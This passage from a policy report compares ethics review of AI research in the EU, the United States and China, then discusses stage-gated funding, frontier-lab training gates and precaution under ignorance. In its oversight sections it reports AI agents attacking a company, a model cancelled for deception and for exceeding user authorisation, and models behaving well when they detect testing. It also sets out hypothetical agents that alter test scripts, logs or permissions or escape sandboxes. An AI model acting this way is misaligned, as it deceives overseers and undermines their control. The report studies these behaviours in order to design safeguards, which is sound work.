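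Part of the duty remains, because the ethics guide still requires applicants to demonstrate the robustness and safety of any AI they use. Unless the topic restores the scientific assessment, the ethics reviewers must check this, and their ability to do so depends on whom the Commission recruits. Since the AI Act excludes most research, a weak answer at this stage may never reach another EU body.

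The Commission could use the exception for particular topics to correct this. It could require evidence of robustness in every call that invites work on autonomous agents or computer attacks, without requiring it from the astronomers. But this would be a topic list, with the weaknesses discussed earlier.

### Section 10343 in the United States

American law has nothing as broad as the Horizon Europe appraisal. The Common Rule protects human subjects, and the new life-sciences policy covers dangerous biological research. For other federally funded research, the nearest equivalent is section 10343 of the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act. The U.S. Code lists the section under the heading "Research ethics."

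Congress took the view that the implications of emerging research "might be apparent as early as the basic research stage", and that considering them when designing and reviewing research may prevent harm. It gave NSF's director 24 months to revise the instructions for proposals to require applicants to include any applicable ethical and societal considerations before NSF makes an award. The director would evaluate these considerations, taking account of relevant comments from peer reviewers, and factor them into the award "as deemed necessary".

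Applicants may describe how their research could enable products or other outcomes that significantly harm society, whether or not anyone intends it. IRBs have to ignore such harms. Applicants may also propose technical or social measures to address the risk, with a plan for carrying them out, and explain how collaborators could help.

The duty is limited, however. Applicants need only consider risks that are "readily foreseeable or quantifiable", and they may instead assert that no such implications are apparent. The code-rewriting team could not honestly assert this, because it has already foreseen that other developers might use its method. It would have to consider that risk even if it could not quantify it, since the wording requires only one or the other. But a team that had never thought about the matter could make the assertion in good faith.

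Much therefore depends on what counts as readily foreseeable. Congress told NSF to collect outside opinion and write clear guidance on this. NSF could define it as what a competent outsider would foresee, rather than what the applicants happened to think of. Reviewers could then dispute a claim that no risk was apparent, and the experience of Stanford's panel suggests they would often have grounds to.

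Congress also wanted NSF to align the new policy with the existing human-subjects rules as far as practicable. This could avoid duplicate paperwork, but the two sets of rules have opposite requirements on long-range effects.

The rest of the section requires NSF to hold competitions for research on the societal implications of the work it funds and on ways to reduce foreseeable risks. NSF must also encourage grant holders to reconsider risks and benefits in their annual reports, but it need not require them to. The section does not create a special panel or a power to halt a project after the award.

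The 24 months ran out on 9 August 2024. NSF had evidently missed the deadline, since it published a request for comment that month on how it should carry out the section. Stanford's organisers replied with the letter described earlier. NSF also deferred the new edition of its proposal guide, where applicants would normally find such a requirement.

It is unclear whether NSF has carried out the duty since then. The deferral suggests that it has not, but NSF could have changed its instructions by another route. The section was still in the U.S. Code in April 2026. A programme officer concerned about safety could cite an unfulfilled statutory duty, but such a duty doesn't require applicants to write about risk.

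### China's general rules of 2023

China started from the same tradition of medical ethics as the United States, but extended review well beyond it. *企业或需自设伦理委员会* ("Companies may need to set up their own ethics committees"), a 2023 note from the law firm Han Kun, describes how attention widened from the life sciences to research in general, and names AI and gene editing as the technologies behind the change. Earlier Chinese documents had mostly stated general principles, with little that organisations could put into practice.

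The practical rules are in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), or trial measures for the ethical review of science and technology. Ten bodies issued them jointly, including the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission. The measures are dated 7 September 2023. The ministry published them on 8 October, and they took effect on 1 December.

Like the rules in many countries, the measures require review of research on people, their data or laboratory animals. They also cover research that doesn't directly involve any of these but may create ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. This can include a language model trained and scored entirely with software, which an American IRB would have no reason to review.

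In the 2023 measures, the Ministry of Science and Technology also gave researchers a general instruction to assess uncertainty and the risks of applying technology objectively, and to treat them with prudence. This resembles a precautionary principle, but the ministry also called for promoting innovation and preventing risk together. The instruction describes an attitude and does not specify any protective step. The measures get their force from the duty to have a project reviewed.

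Organisations that work in AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up an ethics committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. Others may set one up if they need it.

### The AI measures of 2026

A second set of rules adapts this system to AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft, *Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), for comment on 22 August 2025. Ten government bodies adopted the final version on 20 March 2026, according to *China* (2026), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of regulations. It became public on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The measures took effect on issuance, with no transition period for organisations.

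Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes an unofficial translation of the full text of China's 2026 measures. The measures apply to AI research and development within China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They cover companies as well as universities, research institutes and medical institutions. The general rules of 2023 apply to matters the 2026 measures do not cover.

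The duty to have an ethics committee applies only in sensitive areas, because the legal article that imposes it refers back to the 2023 rule, which contains that limit. Geopolitechs describes the duty more broadly, as now covering every organisation that develops AI. An organisation without a suitable committee can send its project to an outside "service centre", which local authorities or ministries may set up. This should help small companies, which would struggle to staff their own committee.

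The project leader starts the process by submitting an application file with three parts:

- a plan that covers the project's aims, staff, funding, algorithms, data sources, tests, expected products and likely users;
- an assessment of the ethical risks from the technology's expected use, with measures to monitor and prevent them and a plan for emergencies;
- a written commitment to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

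The measures cover work that "may pose" ethical risks and set no computing threshold or minimum probability. Like most of the triggers discussed earlier, this one depends on the applicant, because the project leader is the first to judge whether a project qualifies. The code-rewriting team might never apply because it believes in good faith that a tool for editing training code threatens neither dignity nor public order.

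If the leader does apply, the committee chooses among a general, a simplified and an emergency procedure. Under the general procedure, at least five members must attend, including people from different fields, such as AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. This mix makes it less likely that members without technical expertise will have to judge technical questions alone, such as whether an agent can escape from a sandbox. The committee may also invite outside experts with no direct interest in the project, who advise but cannot vote.

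The simplified procedure requires only two members. It applies if the risks are no higher than those of daily life, if researchers make small changes to an approved plan without worsening its balance of risk and benefit, or if a follow-up review covers a project with no major adjustments. The case moves to the general procedure if a reviewer gives a negative opinion or has doubts, or if the reviewers disagree. One sceptical member can therefore force a full meeting, which is a simple safeguard against assigning projects to the wrong procedure.

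### Six criteria and thirty days

The committee concentrates on six subjects:

- Human well-being: the work has scientific and social value, and its risks are reasonable in relation to its benefits.
- Fairness: the choice of training data and the system's design guard against bias, discrimination and exploitation by algorithm.
- Controllability: the system can cope with extreme situations and interference, users can intervene in its basic operation, and the team has plans for monitoring and emergencies.
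- Transparency: the team discloses the system's purpose, logic and risks to a reasonable extent, and uses effective means to make it explainable.
- Accountability: logs record enough about data, algorithms and models to trace what happened at each stage, and the staff are suitably qualified.
- Privacy: the team protects personal data throughout collection, storage, processing and use.

Controllability is the criterion most relevant to autonomous agents. A committee applying it to the code-rewriting team would ask who can intervene in a run and how the agents behave when they run short of storage. The well-being criterion is even broader and gives members reason to weigh the value of the research against its risks to society, which is nearly the opposite of what American IRBs are instructed to do.

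According to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the reviews are meant to confirm that AI does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. Reviewing societal risk requires some view of what a good society is, and in China the government's view prevails. A committee that can block a tool for mass manipulation as a threat to public order can therefore also block one that helps critics of the government organise.

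The committee must decide within 30 calendar days of accepting the application, though it may set a longer period for complex cases or while it waits for more material. It can approve the project, reject it or require changes. Geopolitechs translates the last option as "approval after modification", but the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), which explains the measures, describes it as revision followed by another review. That would mean applicants cannot start work as soon as they have made the changes.

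An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the grounds are sufficient, the committee makes a new decision within seven working days. Three days is little time to commission a new test, so appeals will mostly help applicants who think the committee misread their file.

In public emergencies a committee should generally finish its review within 72 hours. An epidemic might justify this deadline for a project to forecast hospital admissions, but a company's wish to release its chatbot before a competitor does would not.

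### Expert re-examination, and the way around it

In most cases a committee inside the applicant's own organisation decides. Its members may have colleagues on the project and an employer who wants it to succeed, a problem the Ada Lovelace Institute noted in British research. The measures require organisations to ensure that their committees can work independently, but members may still worry that delaying the company's most important product will hurt their chances of promotion.

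For three kinds of development, the measures add outside experts:

- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems that can influence public opinion, mobilise society or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health.

The organisation's committee or a service centre first reviews a listed project. If the project passes, the organisation applies to the relevant ministry or the provincial authorities for re-examination. A group of experts checks whether the first opinion complied with the rules and was reasonable, and replies within 30 days. The committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion. A service centre may do either review, but not both for the same project. A listed project could therefore spend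 60 days under review, plus the time needed to prepare two applications.

The list would apply differently to the report's three invented projects. The persuasive chatbot clearly belongs to the second kind. The code-rewriting agents are highly autonomous, but they would probably not need re-examination because a computing cluster is unlikely to count as a setting with risks to health. The agent that finds security flaws is harder to classify. The English translation refers to "safety risks", but the ministry's word, 安全, means both safety and security. An expert who reads it as "security" could include the agent.

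Under Article 26, a developer may not need the experts' re-examination if its system already requires registration, filing or approval and ethical compliance is a condition or subject of that regulation. China already has such requirements for some recommendation algorithms, generative AI services and "deep synthesis" systems, which produce artificial images, sound and text. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology presents the exemption as a way to reduce companies' compliance burden.

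Avoiding duplicate reviews is reasonable, but the two kinds of review may not be equivalent. Regulators of online services look mainly at a product that the developer wants to offer, while the ethics committee looks at a project that may not have started. If the exemption applies broadly, companies building chatbots that can influence public opinion could skip the expert review because regulators will examine the finished service. The company's own committee would still have to approve the research, but no outside experts would review it.

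### Follow-up and enforcement in China

After approval, project leaders must report changes in ethical risk, and the committee normally reviews each project at least every 12 months, or every six months for the listed kinds. It can suspend or terminate the work. If a listed project's risks change significantly, the committee and the experts must both review it again.

The Chinese committee's power to stop work is formally stronger than anything in the European or American systems because it doesn't depend on a grant. An EU team that loses its funding can continue with a company's money, but a Chinese team would break the rules by doing the same after its committee terminated the project.

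The penalties are less definite, because the measures set none of their own and refer violations to existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. A company that secretly copied medical records would clearly risk punishment under these laws, but it is less obvious what would happen to one that fully protected its data but trained an autonomous agent without asking its committee.

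Organisations must register their committees and listed projects on a national platform and submit annual reports. If officials published summaries of these reports, outsiders could learn how many projects the committees reject and why. They could judge the system better from that information than from the text of the measures.

The clearest evidence of implementation so far is a pilot programme that China's industry ministry announced in May, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). It is to run first in provinces with national pilot zones for AI, where provincial officials are to refine local rules, guide organisations in setting up committees, explore service centres and improve reporting. The programme also includes a national network to monitor ethical risks.

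These tasks suggest that much of the system was still being built a month after the measures appeared. Xinhua does not report how many projects were reviewed or stopped, and it mentions no penalties, so the pilot is evidence that the government is implementing the measures but not yet that it is enforcing them. Committees under the 2023 rules have existed longer, but their work would show little about how the 2026 criteria affect AI research.

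### How far each system reaches

The EU and American systems tie review to government funding. Neither the Horizon Europe appraisal nor section 10343 covers a company that trains a model at its own expense, and the most powerful AI systems mostly come from such companies. Under the AI Act, such a company may still have to notify the Commission of its model and supply information about it, but it does not need approval to start training. China's measures cover these companies but rely mainly on committees that the companies themselves run, which are less independent than Europe's reviewers.

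A government could require companies to submit a few dangerous kinds of research to outside experts for review. China's re-examination list comes close to this, apart from the Article 26 exemption. Europe and the United States would probably need new legislation to do the same, because a funder's conditions bind only those who seek its funding.

| | EU: Horizon Europe | United States: section 10343 | China: 2026 AI measures |
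|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Applicants for EU research grants | Applicants for NSF grants, once NSF revises its instructions | Universities, companies and others whose AI research in China may pose ethical risks |
| What applicants are asked | Answers to the issues table; a self-assessment if any answer is "yes" | Readily foreseeable or quantifiable risks to society, or a statement that none is apparent; mitigation as appropriate | A project plan, a risk assessment with prevention and emergency plans, and a written commitment |
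| Who decides | The Commission, with independent ethics experts | NSF's director, with input from peer reviewers | The organisation's own committee or a service centre; outside experts also examine listed projects |
| Time limit | Any ethics assessment comes before the grant agreement is signed | Before the award; no number of days | 30 days, which the committee can extend; 30 more for expert re-examination; generally 72 hours in emergencies |
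| Power to stop work | Refuse the grant, or later reduce or terminate it | Refuse the award; no new power to halt funded work | Refuse approval, or later suspend or terminate the project, whoever funds it |

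## Staged approval and checks after the award

Most funders decide on a project once, before it starts, when they know least about it. With a stage gate, the funder approves a limited first stage and releases money for the next one only after looking at the results. China's ethics committees also review approved projects every six or twelve months, but a scheduled review may come after the dangerous step rather than just before it, as a gate does.

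### How a stage gate works

The funder first limits what the team may do in the first stage, such as how many experiments it may run, on which machines and with what budget. The limits should be tight enough that the worst result would be tolerable. The funder also writes down the criteria for moving to the next stage before the first one begins, so that nobody can write them to fit the results. When the stage ends, someone with no stake in the project compares the results with the criteria and lets the work continue, requires changes, or stops it.

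A stopping condition applies between gates. If a team has agreed to halt and report when an agent contacts an outside computer, the team must do so on the day that happens, even if the next gate is four months away.

Stage gating comes from business studies, according to the University of Exeter's case study of Richard Owen's work. Companies use it to drop weak products before they spend heavily on them. A diagram in slides from the US National Academies places three gates on a plot of investment against time. Projects usually cost more as they go on, so stopping at the first gate wastes the least money.

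Reviewers have the least information at the first gate. Stilgoe (2015), in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, quotes David Collingridge's dilemma. While people can still control a technology easily, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time they know enough, control is slow and costly. A funder that uses gates tries to get some of that knowledge early by paying for small experiments.

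### The SPICE balloon, 2011–2012

In 2011 three British research councils, including EPSRC, used a stage gate to decide whether the Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) team could fly a balloon. SPICE studied whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, as they do after large volcanic eruptions.

Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but the team also planned one outdoor test. They wanted to hang a 1 km hose, a twentieth of the full length, from a tethered balloon and pump water through it. Parkhill and Pidgeon explain that this would test how the pipe and balloon behaved and whether computer models predicted their movement. It would not test cooling. On the advice of peer reviewers, EPSRC held back the money for this test.

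A conventional safety review would probably have approved the test. Stilgoe reports a strong consensus that it was not particularly risky, because the few dozen litres of water it would release would evaporate before reaching the ground. The test was contentious because the researchers called it the first field test of a geoengineering technology in the UK.

Owen drew up criteria for the gate, and Phil Macnaghten, then at Durham University, chaired the panel. The National Academies slides list an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, a civil society representative and two social scientists on the panel. University of Durham's *Governing science and technology responsibly*, a case study of Macnaghten's work, says there were five criteria. One was a plan for managing the risk of a malfunction. The others concerned wider implications, including what the research might lead to and what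 the public and interested groups thought of it.

The panel met in June 2011 and asked for more work on three of the criteria. It wanted a communications plan to inform public debate, a review of the risks and uncertainties of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, and broader engagement with interested groups. In September the team announced that it would fly the balloon within a few months anyway. Fifty campaign groups then signed a letter to EPSRC and the energy secretary demanding that they cancel the project. EPSRC consulted Macnaghten and postponed the flight so that the team could do the work the panel had asked for. The team and the councils abandoned the test in May 2012, before the balloon had flown.

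Accounts differ on why the test was called off. The University of Durham credits the framework that Owen and Macnaghten developed, and the Exeter case study quotes a letter saying that the team decided "in part" in response to its reviews. Both universities wrote these documents to show that their research had influenced policy. Stilgoe, who also helped develop the framework, writes that the researchers called off the test themselves, citing concerns about intellectual property and how to govern geoengineering. The panel never refused the test. It probably contributed by creating a delay during which these concerns could become more pressing, but the campaigners' letter and a heated media debate happened in the same months, and nobody can separate their effects.

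The wording of the criteria mattered because a panel that had asked only about the balloon could have approved the trial. *Deliberating stratospheric aerosols for climate geoengineering and the SPICE project* (2013) reports that in a public dialogue held for the councils' review, almost all participants would allow the trial, but very few were comfortable with using the technology.

David Keith, a leading geoengineering researcher, and the lawyer Edward Parson proposed a simpler rule that would ban experiments above a certain size and allow those below a much lower limit. Researchers would know the limits in advance, and nobody could hold up a harmless test by speculating about the distant future. But a rule based on size would not have settled the dispute over SPICE, which was about the purpose of the test. Keith himself thought the test misguided because of its purpose. He told the BBC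 that it would help make the technique cheaper, when the real problems were who would control it and what it would do to the environment.

The councils stopped one balloon but did not set rules for later ones. In May 2026, NERC, another of the three funders, was still planning to work with the government and ARIA, a British research agency, to develop a framework for this kind of research (NERC, 2026).

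### What a pilot is worth

Simple arithmetic shows when a gate is better than an immediate yes or no. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of being harmful, and is worth −100 if harmful and +10 if harmless. Funding it in full is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average. Refusing it is worth 0, so a funder with only these two choices should refuse.

Now suppose a pilot costs 1 and always detects the harm. Nine times in ten, the pilot finds no harm, and the project goes ahead and yields 10. Otherwise, the funder stops the project. The plan's expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.

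If the pilot detects the harm only 80% of the time, a harmful project goes undetected in 2% of cases. This causes an average loss of 2, so the plan is worth 6. For a detection rate *d*, the plan is worth 9 − 10(1 − *d*) − 1, or 10*d* − 2.

| Decision | Average value |
|---|---|
| Fund in full | −1 |
| Refuse | 0 |
| Pilot that detects harm 100% of the time | 8 |
| Pilot that detects harm 80% of the time | 6 |
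| Pilot that detects harm 20% of the time | 0 |
| Pilot that detects harm 10% of the time | −1 |

Even a fairly poor pilot can be worth funding, because the harm is so much larger than the pilot's cost, but refusal is better if the pilot has less than a 20% chance of detecting a harmful project. If a pilot with an 80% chance of detection finds no problem, the chance of harm falls from 10% to about 2%, low enough to justify the full project.

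These figures assume that the pilot raises no false alarms and causes no harm. If the 80% pilot wrongly flagged one in five harmless projects, it would be worth 4.2 instead of 6. If a harmful project did a quarter of its damage during the pilot, even perfect detection would be worth only 5.5. If it did all its damage then, the plan would be worth −2, less than full funding, because the funder would pay for the test and still suffer the harm. The plan is also worth −2 if the funder carries on regardless of the result.

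The value of a pilot also depends on the chance of harm. At 1%, a perfect pilot and full funding are both worth 8.9, and below that, full funding is better. At 50%, a pilot must detect at least 92% of harmful projects to be better than refusal. Gates therefore suit projects with a real but uncertain chance of serious harm. Routine projects don't need them, and most pilots can't test very dangerous projects well enough.

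The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the underlying argument in 1974, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A planner deciding whether to build on a wild valley, for example, can build now or later but can never restore it, and will know more next year about what the valley is worth. Arrow and Fisher showed that such a planner should be more reluctant to build now than the expected benefits alone would suggest, even if indifferent to risk. Building gives up the chance to act on later information, and economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value.

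In the invented example, the best immediate choice is worth 0. Learning first adds 9 with a perfect pilot, or 7 with 80% detection, before subtracting the pilot's cost. In Arrow and Fisher's model, knowledge arrives with time, but a funder usually has to pay for it. A funder that refuses a project and never reconsiders it gives up the same chance to learn.

### Phased research on AI consciousness

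Research that might create conscious AI could also harm the systems themselves. If an AI system can have experiences that feel bad, its builders may cause it to suffer, and they may then copy it many times. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) proposes that organisations approach such systems in phases.

An organisation would try to understand the systems it has already built before starting new ones, and would add capacities linked to consciousness gradually. It would assess systems for consciousness at several points, such as before and during training and before and after release. Independent experts would audit this process, and outside experts would advise on whether to proceed. Butlin and Lappas want small steps partly because of what AI safety researchers call overhangs, which are hidden abilities in a system that a modest change can unlock.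 A large step might produce a system with much richer experiences than its makers realised.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a worldwide moratorium on this research instead. Butlin and Lappas reply that developers could create conscious systems by accident while developing other abilities. They cite Perceiver, an AI design that unintentionally included some elements of a "global workspace", a structure that one prominent theory associates with consciousness. If they are right, refusing the research is worth less than the 0 in the invented calculation, because the harm could happen anyway and nobody would know how to recognise it.

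Under Butlin and Lappas's proposal, organisations may deliberately build conscious systems only if this would contribute significantly to understanding them or preventing their mistreatment, and if effective measures minimise suffering. An organisation that thinks it has built one inadvertently should generally pause. The proposal is incomplete as an approval test because it sets no probability of consciousness at which work must stop, and current assessments give only qualitative answers.

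Nobody can measure how often such an assessment would detect consciousness in a conscious AI system, because there is no system that everyone agrees is conscious. The detection rate could be above the break-even point or well below it. The organisation also makes its own decision about whether to continue. Its outside experts only advise, and the principles are voluntary unless an investor or funder requires them.

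### Company gates for frontier training

AI companies began writing checkpoints into their own policies before research funders made much use of them in AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes early policies that set conditions for halting development and deployment if a company's precautions were not enough to manage the risks. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that the companies also intended to explore oversight by boards or outsiders.

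In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may fall behind a careless one. But whether Anthropic pauses now depends partly on its competitors' progress, which no safety test measures, and the company presumably judges its own lead.

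After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on hold in August while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model and its safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also reports that when monitoring suggests a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Uncertainty therefore leads to a pause, as under a strong precautionary clause. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

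In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long relied on safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

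*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure for approving and pausing training runs. The training team first argues that its training methods, sandbox and monitoring make the run acceptably safe. A colleague who didn't help make that argument then looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the team must respond. Senior leaders review the result, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

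The dissent report improves on a form that only the applicants write. The vetoes are harder to assess. If three leaders each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time. But these three read the same documents and work for the same company, so they are likely to miss the same flaws. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, identifies them as the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist, and would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff so that the power is not confined to one level of management.

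By November OpenAI had extended the idea to a model's whole development, which *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides into research, internal use and release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that they don't get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. He mentions no power to stop a training run.

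These gates have had some effect. OpenAI cancelled the release of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. Altman called this part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The case therefore shows that the company will drop a model that is both unsafe and unattractive to customers, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a dangerous model that customers wanted. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told WBOI in *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that with a competitor close behind, the question is whether the public can trust any of these companies to weigh the risk as the public would.

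InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want every company to show adequate safeguards each time its models are about to cross a shared capability threshold. The thresholds would be based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

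### Three gates for the code-rewriting agents

A university funder could apply the same method to the invented team that wants agents to rewrite training code. Instead of approving 2,000 runs on the shared computing cluster, it would divide them into three stages:

| | Gate 1: before using the shared cluster | Gate 2: before most of the runs | Gate 3: before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage that leads to it | 300 runs on an isolated machine, some with storage kept short | 200 runs on the cluster | The other 1,500 runs |
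| Criterion for going on | Logs account for every file that the agents wrote | At least 90% of reported improvements hold up on data the agents have never used | Agents find at least half of the errors that the team planted in the code |
| Stopping condition | An agent writes outside its own storage or reaches another computer | An agent alters a test script, its logs or its permissions | Training becomes more than 30% faster |
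| Who decides | The cluster manager | Two outside experts whom the funder appoints | A funder's panel that includes safety researchers with no stake in the project |

The first two stopping conditions concern failures. The agents no longer have permission to edit test scripts, so if they altered one, the restriction would have failed, and the team should pause while it works out why.

The third stopping condition is more unusual because the team has to halt when its method works too well. A large speed-up makes other developers more likely to copy the method, which is the third hazard in the team's register. The panel could still approve full publication, or ask the team to describe the results without releasing the code. It could also let the agents continue only as error-finders, which is the "change" option in practice. The 30% limit is a judgement. Another funder might choose 20% or 50%,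 but it has to set the limit before anyone sees the result.

Three hundred runs would reveal a fault that causes deletions in 0.1% of runs only 26% of the time, not far above the 20% break-even point in the invented calculation. If those runs missed it, the fault would have an 82% chance of causing at least one deletion in the next 1,700. The cluster manager therefore still has reason to make backups after the project passes the first gate.

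### How gates fail

By a project's last gate, people have put money and years of work into it, but past spending matters to the decision only if it makes the remaining work cheaper. Suppose a funder has paid £400,000 of a £500,000 grant when new evidence puts the remaining expected benefit at £150,000 and the expected harm at £80,000. Finishing would cost another £100,000, so continuing would lose £30,000 on average and the funder should stop. A panel that can't bear to waste the £400,000 will continue anyway. If finishing cost only £50,000, continuing would be right, even if the original award had been a mistake.

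Some of the pressure is personal, since a doctoral student whose thesis depends on the last 1,500 runs will not want to report a problem in the first hundred. A funder can reduce this pressure by guaranteeing salaries for some months after a stop and by letting people who did not approve the original award decide whether to stop. Companies have a harder problem. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, says that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

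Criteria also tend to loosen as a team gets close to them. If the agents speed up training by 33%, the team can argue, correctly, that the 30% limit was arbitrary and, perhaps also correctly, that one of the tests was unusual. Criteria do sometimes turn out to be badly chosen, so the funder can accept changes, but only if someone outside the team submits them in writing, with reasons, and only for stages that have not yet begun. SPICE came close to failing in this way when the team announced its flight before meeting the panel's requests, and EPSRC had to enforce them.

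The hardest problem to notice is a pilot that doesn't resemble the full project. Stilgoe reports that the climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues argue geoengineering can't be tested without full-scale deployment, because natural variations in the climate would hide the effect of anything smaller. Other researchers think careful scaling could reveal the effect. Similarly, a model in a short training run may never acquire the abilities that make the long run dangerous. A capable model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI tells teams in its guidelines to track this, according to 卜.

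Either problem lowers the detection rate without anyone knowing. A funder that believes its pilot detects 80% of harmful projects expects a value of 6, but if the true rate is 10%, the plan is worth −1, no better than funding everything in full. The funder can check the rate by planting faults, for example by having the team add a few deliberately misbehaving agents to the pilot and counting how many the monitors catch. This measures detection only for hazards that somebody has already thought of. The funder can also keep each stage only modestly larger than the last, so that each serves as a pilot for the next.

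## Precautions against hazards nobody has identified

Planted faults, topic lists and risk registers work only if someone has already imagined the hazard. An unknown hazard is one that neither the applicants nor the reviewers have thought of when the funder approves the project. Such hazards are not rare. In *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in a European collection of case studies, Gee concludes that societies have a limited capacity to foresee and prevent disasters, especially when powerful interests oppose action.

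A funder that can't name a hazard can still limit how far any accident could spread and require the team to stop if something happens that the approved plan had ruled out.

### Stirling's four kinds of incomplete knowledge

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, sorts incomplete knowledge by whether people know what could happen and whether they know how likely it is. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, reserves "risk" for cases where they know both with confidence. Under uncertainty, they can list the outcomes but have no firm basis for the probabilities. Under ambiguity, they disagree about the outcomes, such as what counts as harm, and may still disagree after the event. Under ignorance, they cannot fully describe either the outcomes or the probabilities.

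The invented team whose agents rewrite training code faces all four. The tools in the last column adapt Stirling's suggestions to grant review.

| Condition | Example from the project | Suitable review tools |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The cluster's disks fail during the runs | Accident records and expected losses |
| Uncertainty | An agent deletes other groups' files | Scenarios, ranges instead of single figures, and checks on how much the answer depends on the assumptions |
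| Ambiguity | Other developers train models faster, which some people call progress and others a danger | Mixed panels, published dissent, and rankings of the options under different values |
| Ignorance | Nobody can give one in advance | Monitoring, limits on the work, and choices that someone can reverse |

Stirling warns that the four usually occur together, so a reviewer can't file a proposal under just one of them. He objects that officials treat everything as risk because risk can be expressed as a number. In a 2010 article, he compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave a tiny range of error or none, yet their results differed by orders of magnitude and could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. A funder that receives one precise risk score may not have seen other scores that differ widely from it.

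Some statisticians object that any event can be given a probability. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, accepts that people can assign subjective probabilities, but denies that these add up to a single objective figure. A funder has to act as if it held some probability, but if its five experts put the chance of serious harm anywhere from 1% to 40%, the spread is more useful than the average. Stirling offers as a model the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, which publishes its members' differing recommendations and their reasons.

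Better probability estimates would not have helped in his examples of ignorance. Chemicals that seemed inert damaged the ozone layer through a mechanism that the risk assessments did not include. People outside formal risk assessment were the first to notice the early warnings about ozone damage, mad cow disease and hormone-disrupting chemicals.

Assessors can still look at what Stirling calls proxies for possible harm. A chemical that travels far and persists for decades deserves care even if nobody knows what it does, because any harm it caused would be widespread and lasting. For an AI agent, reasonable proxies are how long it can act without supervision, what it can access, how many copies run at once, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Reviewers can find all of these in a project plan without predicting what will go wrong.

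### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting reduces ignorance about a technology's effects, but it also makes the technology harder to control. The sociologist David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980, and stage gates are meant to soften it. By the time the harm is apparent, in words that *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes, "control has become costly and slow". Railways, keyboards and cities built around cars all became hard to change once other things depended on them.

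Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct and systems that are easy to control, and to keep alternatives open. A team that keeps alternatives open gives up some of the speed and savings that come from committing to one.

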